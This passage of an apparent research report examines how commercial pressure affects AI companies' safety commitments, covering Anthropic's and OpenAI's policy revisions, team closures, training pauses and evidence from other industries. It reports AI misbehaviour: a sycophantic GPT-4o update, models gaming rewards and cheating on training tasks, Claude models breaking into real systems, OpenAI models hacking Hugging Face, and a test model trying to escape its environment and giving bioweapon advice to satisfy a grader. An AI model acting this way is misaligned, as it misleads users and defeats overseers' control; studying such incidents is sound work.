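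A choice experiment could test how customers weigh safety against price by offering them products that differ only in those two respects. The closest well-known example concerns privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card with anonymous purchases or a $12 card with purchases linked to their names. When offered a swap, about half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. People demanded much more money to give up a protection they already had than they would pay to get it. If the same is true of AI, customers may punish a company for removing a safeguard but pay little for a new one.

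Share prices could show whether investors expect safety to increase profits, but there is little data on AI developers yet. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026. Google's parent company earns most of its money from other products, so its share price is weak evidence of how investors view the safety of its models.

### Safeguards that cost sales

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also presents safety as part of its identity in its S-1, describing its legal structure on the cover page as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

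The risk section, however, warns that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anthropic once delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Customers have some interest in this kind of security, but much less than the public. If a criminal group steals a model, existing customers can keep using it, while the group's potential victims face a new danger.

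Anthropic's data rules show the conflict more directly. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had arranged for the company to keep none of the text they sent to its models or received from them. According to an Anthropic notice, the company ended this arrangement for its Fable models on 9 June 2026 so that it could look for misuse, but kept it for its other models. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their data.

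The purpose was to catch customers who misused the model, for example by hacking another company. An honest bank gained almost nothing from this and lost some control over its confidential information. In terms of the table above, Anthropic was asking buyers to accept more of a risk they feel to reduce one that falls on others.

Mowshowitz lists the data rule among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, including customers' dislike of some Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue the rule alone cost, so it may have been a small factor. But Anthropic considered the issue important enough to discuss in its S-1 and to develop a different system.

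Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to store it, while Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. The technology news site The Stack reported that Anthropic designed the system after consulting companies in regulated industries and a group whose members include security chiefs from large US financial institutions. OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month earlier. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's version reached a public test phase in November.

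In this case, customer pressure led two competitors to look for a form of monitoring that burdened customers less, rather than to abandon monitoring. That is a better result than we would expect if safety and sales simply conflicted, and it may partly be because both companies were asking for access to data. If one had offered an equally capable model with no monitoring, the other would have found it much harder to keep its own rule. It is also uncertain how well the new system works, since a customer that holds the records might be able to hide or delete them.

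### The Pentagon dispute

After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop the two usage limits on its models described earlier, it lost its US government business and the Department of War named it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement still left broad room for military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

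In this case, a large customer wanted fewer restrictions, and the people the restrictions protected were not customers. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the classified networks, because a competitor was ready to supply it. In purely commercial terms, the company gave up revenue and took on a legal dispute for a benefit it could not charge anyone for.

The costs went beyond the lost contracts. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and said that other customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Firms that sell to the military have an obvious reason to avoid a supplier it has blacklisted. The legal dispute was still unresolved when Anthropic filed its S-1 in October. A district court had largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government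 had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

In the S-1, the company also treats its general position on safety as a political risk, warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

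Consumers reacted differently, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. Axios took this as a sign that putting competitive power ahead of safety may not win over consumers. The chatbot was no safer than it had been a week earlier, so the people who downloaded it were apparently rewarding the company for how it treated others, which a model of self-interested buyers would not predict.

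The download chart is weak evidence of willingness to pay, though. The app is free to download, the dispute gave Claude enormous publicity, and a chart position doesn't show how many people kept using the app or subscribed. In addition, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, not consumers.

Those businesses did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, and the company overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data in April. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the refusal did not ruin it.

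### When users prefer the less safe product

Customers sometimes reward a harmful feature. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it absurdly flattering. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after widespread ridicule and complaints.

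According to OpenAI, this happened after it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and followed the users' ratings.

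The users in those trials gave the company accurate information about what they enjoyed. A flattering answer is pleasant immediately, but if it leads to a bad decision, the harm comes later and the user may never connect it with the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

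In Tsoy's model, safety training always lowers a firm's costs. But training a chatbot not to flatter people can raise costs, because the company may lose users. More competition then makes the problem worse. If five companies offer chatbots and four of them reduce flattery, the fifth can attract the people who miss it.

The quick withdrawal of the update shows that flattery became a commercial problem once it was obvious enough for people to share examples and mock them. A milder version might have raised the ratings without provoking a reaction. There is also some evidence that users will stay attached to a warm, agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Their reasons included the older model's writing style and habit, but some said they had lost a friend.

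Business customers give AI companies some reason to invest in safety. A company that pays for an AI model to check its accounts wants to know about the errors, and it can compare the model's answers with the results. But the person who uses the model is often not the one who pays for it. Employees may prefer an assistant that praises their draft reports, and if their employer chooses software by asking them which one they like, it will buy the flattering one.

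## What have AI companies done with their safety commitments under commercial pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened safety commitments since 2024, and in August 2026 both interrupted some of their training for safety reasons. People at the two companies have sometimes named competition as a reason for weakening the commitments. There was nearly always another possible reason, such as a reorganisation, a promise that proved unworkable, or a government with little interest in regulation.

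### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed three teams whose work concerned advanced AI and its effects, and press reports add a fourth.

| Team | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI | Dissolved it in October 2024 |
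| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity | Disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models and designing ways to contain them | Reportedly disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of safety work losing out to other priorities. It reportedly never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the complaint before joining it later that month.

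OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was much smaller. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. The team promoted OpenAI's mission, which is quite different from testing models, so its closure is weak evidence about safety spending.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models hacked Hugging Face. In a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which different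 senior people are responsible for different dangers, but they differ on whether it amounts to a team.

The timing fits a commercial explanation. OpenAI was preparing to go public, it reportedly described the change as streamlining, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. But the company also shut down Sora, its video app, so it did not cut only safety work. The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved such work closer to the engineers for that reason. But the people judging whether a model is too dangerous may then sit in the teams that want to release it.

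A team's closure shows that a company has reorganised its staff, but not whether it does less safety work. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many staff and how much computing power OpenAI assigned to safety before and after the closure, and OpenAI has not published either figure.

### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some of its most powerful models, instead of the months they once had. It cited eight people familiar with the process, who linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

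Both accounts could be true. An afternoon of automated testing may replace a week of manual work, but it will not find dangers that nobody thought to write a test for, such as those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

The same month, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

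The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available from one company, a second company adds little risk by offering it too. This holds best when the two products are close substitutes, and less well if the second company has ten times as many users or a more capable model. If several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful of them can release the others from their stricter requirements, even though each adjustment looks small. The public announcement is the main protection against this, because governments would at least learn from it that standards were falling.

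### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company named levels of dangerous ability and the set of safeguards it would need at each one, and called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters to block help with biological weapons, as well as security meant to stop criminals from stealing the model.

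Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it or an equivalent stopgap, the company would delete the model's files and pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by governments.

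A footnote contained an exception. If another developer passed one of the danger levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The original exception, from 2023, covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe.

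Anthropic had also made smaller changes before 2026. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published when Claude 4 Opus came out that May, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Eight days before releasing Claude 4 Opus, its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that hold the model. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal the model and that the main danger at this level came from outside users. That argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the release date also influenced the standard.

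### The February 2026 revision

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards that Anthropic lacks | Pause training until they are in place | No general promise to pause; publish an assessment of the risk and the reasons for going ahead |
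| Protection against theft by governments | Required at the higher danger levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Required before the next danger level | A published "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |
| Reports | Summaries when a model comes out | A report on the overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the danger under control, it also promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

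Neither promise applies if three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless, even though that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A company loses little by waiting if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are waiting too.

In the two-firm game described earlier, the only stable strategy at the highest level of risk was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP came fairly close to this, since the company began with strict requirements and reserved the right to lower them. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company now begins with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both take this newer approach, each may wait for the other to strengthen its requirements first.

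Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable, though not necessarily to delay a release for it. Later versions restored some of the old language. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Anthropic described this addition, first made in April, as mostly a clarification.

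The revision soon mattered in practice. In an amended S-1 dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, based on the models it expected rather than those it had. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold required protection against theft by governments. The old wording referred to what a model could do, so it might not have applied yet, but Anthropic would have been close to having to meet that standard or stop.

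### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy, Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

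In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three further problems. First, the company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high. Second, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the higher requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet. The research institute RAND considers its strictest security standard "currently not possible" and says that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

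Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company" because it would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

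This is some of the most direct evidence that commercial stakes can affect a developer's judgement of risk, and it comes from someone defending the company. Karnofsky concludes that a company will assess its models more honestly if it does not punish itself for a bad result. One could also conclude that someone else should do the assessment. The new policy partly does this by adding outside review, but Williams and Freund note that only narrow conditions trigger the review and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

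Karnofsky also doubts the part of Anthropic's official explanation that describes a collective-action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all held back. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would not be enough, because those companies would not want to join. He also says that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the lack of regulation did not surprise him.

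His view that the old policy also did some good has some support. He believes that Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy. That work needed many departments to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He thinks the security goals worked less well because the company may have put too much effort into a few prominent measures and too little into ordinary weaknesses.

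### The critics' reply

Most of the critics' anger was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promises, but still holds it responsible for making them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. But he says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that this helped them answer people who objected to their working there.

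As Anthropic's defenders point out, the policy always allowed for revisions and had an exception for careless competitors, but that exception was narrower than what replaced it. Under the old text, Anthropic could relax only if another developer had passed a danger level or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may now pass one first. Some employees had also presented the promise as firm. When an outsider complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

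A second criticism concerns the competition that Anthropic cites. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years holding up regulation that would have bound all of them, and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for rules that cover everyone.

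Others worried that the eleven companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's might follow its example and weaken theirs without adding the new reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

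Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's revision but then changed their minds. They reason that the company could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, and they prefer the last option. This is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, which they already thought likely. But even then the promise might have had some value, because a company that has to break a public commitment on the day it releases a dangerous model will attract much more attention than one that publishes a report explaining why it went ahead.

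Greed alone also doesn't easily explain the revision, because in the same month Anthropic gave up its federal business by refusing to drop two limits on the use of its models. It was willing to lose revenue to restrict how customers used its models, but it would not promise to stop building new ones while competitors continued. This behavior is consistent both with mainly wanting to win and with believing that safety depends on staying at the frontier.

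### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect such a policy to lead any frontier company to make a significant pause alone. OpenAI's framework was first seriously tested six months later.

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of its hacking ability. Early evidence suggested that Astra might be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

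Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in its own account it named the incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made its work more urgent. Immediately after the incident, the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet.

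OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. It let training and tests continue if they met the new security requirements, and kept a significant number of others paused until they did. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough. It moved safety and alignment research into the secure systems first.

OpenAI has not said what the halt cost. In 2025 it spent an average of about $730 million on research and development every two weeks. The halt covered only part of that work, and OpenAI could use some of the idle computing power for other research, so the direct cost was probably well below that of two full weeks of research in 2026. The delay may have mattered more, since two weeks is about a ninth of the four months that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. In Gan's race model, finishing two weeks later worsens a company's odds against a rival by about 4 percent.

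There is little sign that rivals gained much. Anthropic, the closest rival, paused some of its own training in the same weeks. Customers were still using models that OpenAI had trained earlier, so any loss would have appeared only when the next model came out late. Mowshowitz lists a strong OpenAI model among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly that quarter.

Astra eventually came out, and in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those results don't show whether OpenAI restarted, reduced or replaced the largest training run. In August, the company said only that it would first do smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, without giving a date.

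### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some model testing and training. In July, the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it trains models.

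It had also taken some costly steps earlier in the year, before any of these incidents.

| Step | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes part of a training run (February) | The model was learning to game its rewards | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic stops all changes to its training tasks (April) | Faulty tasks were getting through its checks | About a month |
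| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (April) | More capable models and more use of AI agents inside the company | Until early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on models intended for release (August) | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run (August) | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
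| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks (August) | Claude's break-ins during tests | Several weeks; most had resumed by 31 August |

The reassignment in April is the easiest to compare with sales. Assuming an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 150 engineers for three months would cost about $19 million. Anthropic's product teams also stopped work on most new features, which was a larger sacrifice. Yet revenue rose by 144 percent in that quarter. It might have risen faster with the new features, but a frontier developer could evidently pause its product plans for a few months without losing its customers.

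The April freeze also shows that speed can undermine safety even when nobody cuts a safety budget. Anthropic says that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. When it paused to check, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using, including some that a model could complete by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

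Anthropic trained a model on 80 of the flawed tasks to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly in the same hacking simulations, but Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents. It does not say that it produced tasks so quickly because of competition, though a company without close rivals would have had less reason to hurry.

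The pauses were real but limited. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of ad hoc ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic's pause of several weeks on part of its training probably doesn't meet that condition.

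Self-interest also explains much of this restraint. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a second round of hacking by their models could have led to lawsuits, new laws and nervous investors. In terms of the invented example at the start, the incidents raised the share of the damage the company expected to bear, which made safety work a better investment.

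### OpenAI's postponed share sale

In September 2026, OpenAI ruled out going public that year. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first as concern grew over the pace of AI development. Altman had already backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for companies to slow down in developing more powerful models.

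Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale two months later and raised $81.3 billion, so in this case a competitor clearly got money that OpenAI chose not to seek. OpenAI gave up less than that amount, because it had raised $122 billion privately earlier in the year and could still sell shares later. Staying private also spares it quarterly reports and impatient public shareholders while it may need to delay a model again.

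Safety may not have been the only reason. Twelve executives, including the former finance chief, had left OpenAI that year by August, according to a *Business Insider* count cited by The Next Web. Companies usually want a settled management team before going public. OpenAI would also have had to describe the Hugging Face incident to investors in detail, along with any legal claims that might follow.

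### Scorecards

Systematic measures might show whether these events are part of a trend. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, which campaigns for stricter regulation. A panel of independent experts reviews public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the overall grade is the average.

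| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The grades rose over a year in which OpenAI shortened its tests and added its clause about rivals. This may be partly because the index depends heavily on what companies publish, and they published more. The institute also changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, which may explain part of a rise from D+ to C. In July 2025, no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

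The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on whether they disclose 100 specific facts about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had made the questions harder and assessed a different set of companies.

Late and missing safety reports are relatively easy to count. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after launch. These cases are consistent with companies rushing releases. But counting them doesn't measure the quality of the reports, so a thin report published on time scores better than a thorough one published a week late.

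### Was competition the cause?

The strongest evidence of commercial pressure comes from insiders who described it: the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* about shorter tests, the Anthropic executive who spoke to *TIME*, and Karnofsky, who described the pressure to find that models were safe. OpenAI and Anthropic also included provisions about competitors in their policies, which strongly suggests that competition affected their decisions.

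Even so, we cannot tell from these cases how much of the change was due to competition. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies' models became far more capable, their staff and revenue grew many times over, and the US government lost interest in regulating them. Any of these could have led a company to rewrite a policy from 2023. All the frontier developers also faced strong competition throughout, so there is no similar company without rivals for comparison. Competition was just as strong in August 2026, when both companies paused, as in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise, but by August their models had broken into other people's computers.

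The record is also incomplete, and the gaps could make companies look either better or worse than they are. Journalists hear about a safety team that closes but seldom about one that doubles in size. Companies announce pauses that make them look responsible, but a test they quietly skipped may never become public.

A fair comparison would need a measurable outcome, such as the number of days testers have with a finished model before its release, and a change in competition that the developers did not cause. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with R1, a capable and cheap model that anyone could download. Researchers could compare testing times before and after that date at developers whose products competed closely with R1 and at developers whose products did not. If the average fell from 40 days to 25 in the first group and from 40 to 35 in the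 second, the first group's extra 10-day drop would be an estimate of the effect of competition.

The researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, since a more dangerous model needs longer tests. They would also have to account for automation, which shortens testing at every developer. R1 may also have changed developers' views about which risks were worth testing for. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusual release could distort the result, and the study would need several surprise releases like R1. It would also need dates that most developers don't publish, although a company could publish them for every model without revealing anything about how the model works.

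## What do other industries show about finances, competition and safety?

Airlines, mines, factories and vehicle inspectors have decades of records on accidents, profits and rivals, so economists can compare hundreds or thousands of firms instead of a handful of AI developers. Most studies on finances find that firms short of money are less safe. The evidence on competition is more mixed, and its effect depends largely on what a firm loses when something goes wrong.

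### Profits, debt and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used the earlier year's margin because accidents reduce profits, and she controlled for differences in routes and experience and for the general improvement in safety over time. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

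The average airline had a fatal accident only once in six years, and because accidents were so rare, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the estimated effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link arose because some airlines had good managers who produced both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely.

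A later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to it. Managers who can only just reach a target may be the most tempted to trim costs. If so, a company may take more risks when it expects to narrowly meet investors' quarterly forecasts than when it has no hope of meeting them.

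Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, which makes them easier to study. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched official injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 US firms. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. At a plant with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate, that is about two more injuries a year. Changes in debt were not associated with injury rates in earlier years, so injuries probably did not cause the debt.

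Heavily indebted firms may differ from others in ways that don't appear in their accounts, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a temporary tax break let companies bring foreign profits home at a lower tax rate. In 2008, the financial crisis hurt firms that happened to have large debts falling due. Rising oil prices gave oil companies money that they could spend on their other businesses. Injuries generally fell at firms that gained cash and rose at firms that lost it, and the estimates imply that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 percent. The oil test relied on only 19 firms, but a competing explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three events.

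Studies using other measures of safety mostly find similar results. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of failing, had more frequent and more severe product recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure because they happen only after a firm discovers and admits a fault. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined firms that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them, and found that the lenders' pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at indebted firms, but Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small and that it counted violations instead of injuries.

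Cohn and Wardlaw think that safety budgets are vulnerable because their benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A firm that needs cash this year may turn down a repair that would more than pay for itself over five years. Cutting safety spending can leave even shareholders worse off, since firms with higher injury rates were also worth less.

### When business is good

Strong demand can also make a firm less safe. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines, which sell their metal at world market prices that no single mine controls. They found that when the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, the mine's injury rate rose by 0.15 percent and inspectors found 0.13 percent more safety violations. If the effect grows in proportion, a 40 percent price rise would raise the injury rate by 6 percent.

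This seems to contradict the studies of debt, because a mine has more cash when its metal sells for more. But miners produce nothing while they are training or doing maintenance, and each hour of lost production loses more revenue when the metal is valuable. To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own several mines. When the price of one mine's metal rose, the company had more cash to spend at its other mines, but an hour of work at the mines for other metals was worth no more than before. Injuries at those mines fell. Extra money therefore made mines safer, but when it came from a higher price for the mine's own metal, the pressure to produce more outweighed that benefit.

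### Competition among vehicle inspectors

In many places, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, and most drivers want a pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and the garage also lost their repair business.

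Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Three other results suggest that the cause was competition and not some other feature of busy areas. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect nearly disappeared for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

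The effect in New York is small, perhaps because nearly every garage there already had competitors a short drive away. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and about half of the areas have only one. When a competitor arrived, the share of older cars passing the pollution test rose from about 90 to 95 percent, so testers rejected about half as many of them. Most of the change came with the first competitor. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testers, they found almost no effect.

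Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in the areas that gained a tester. Competition may not explain the whole increase, because the government mainly added testers where the number of cars was growing. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents, even though testers also became more lenient about brakes and other safety faults. They suggest that drivers still learned about these faults and repaired them later. Drivers have a personal reason to fix bad brakes but hardly any to fix a dirty exhaust.

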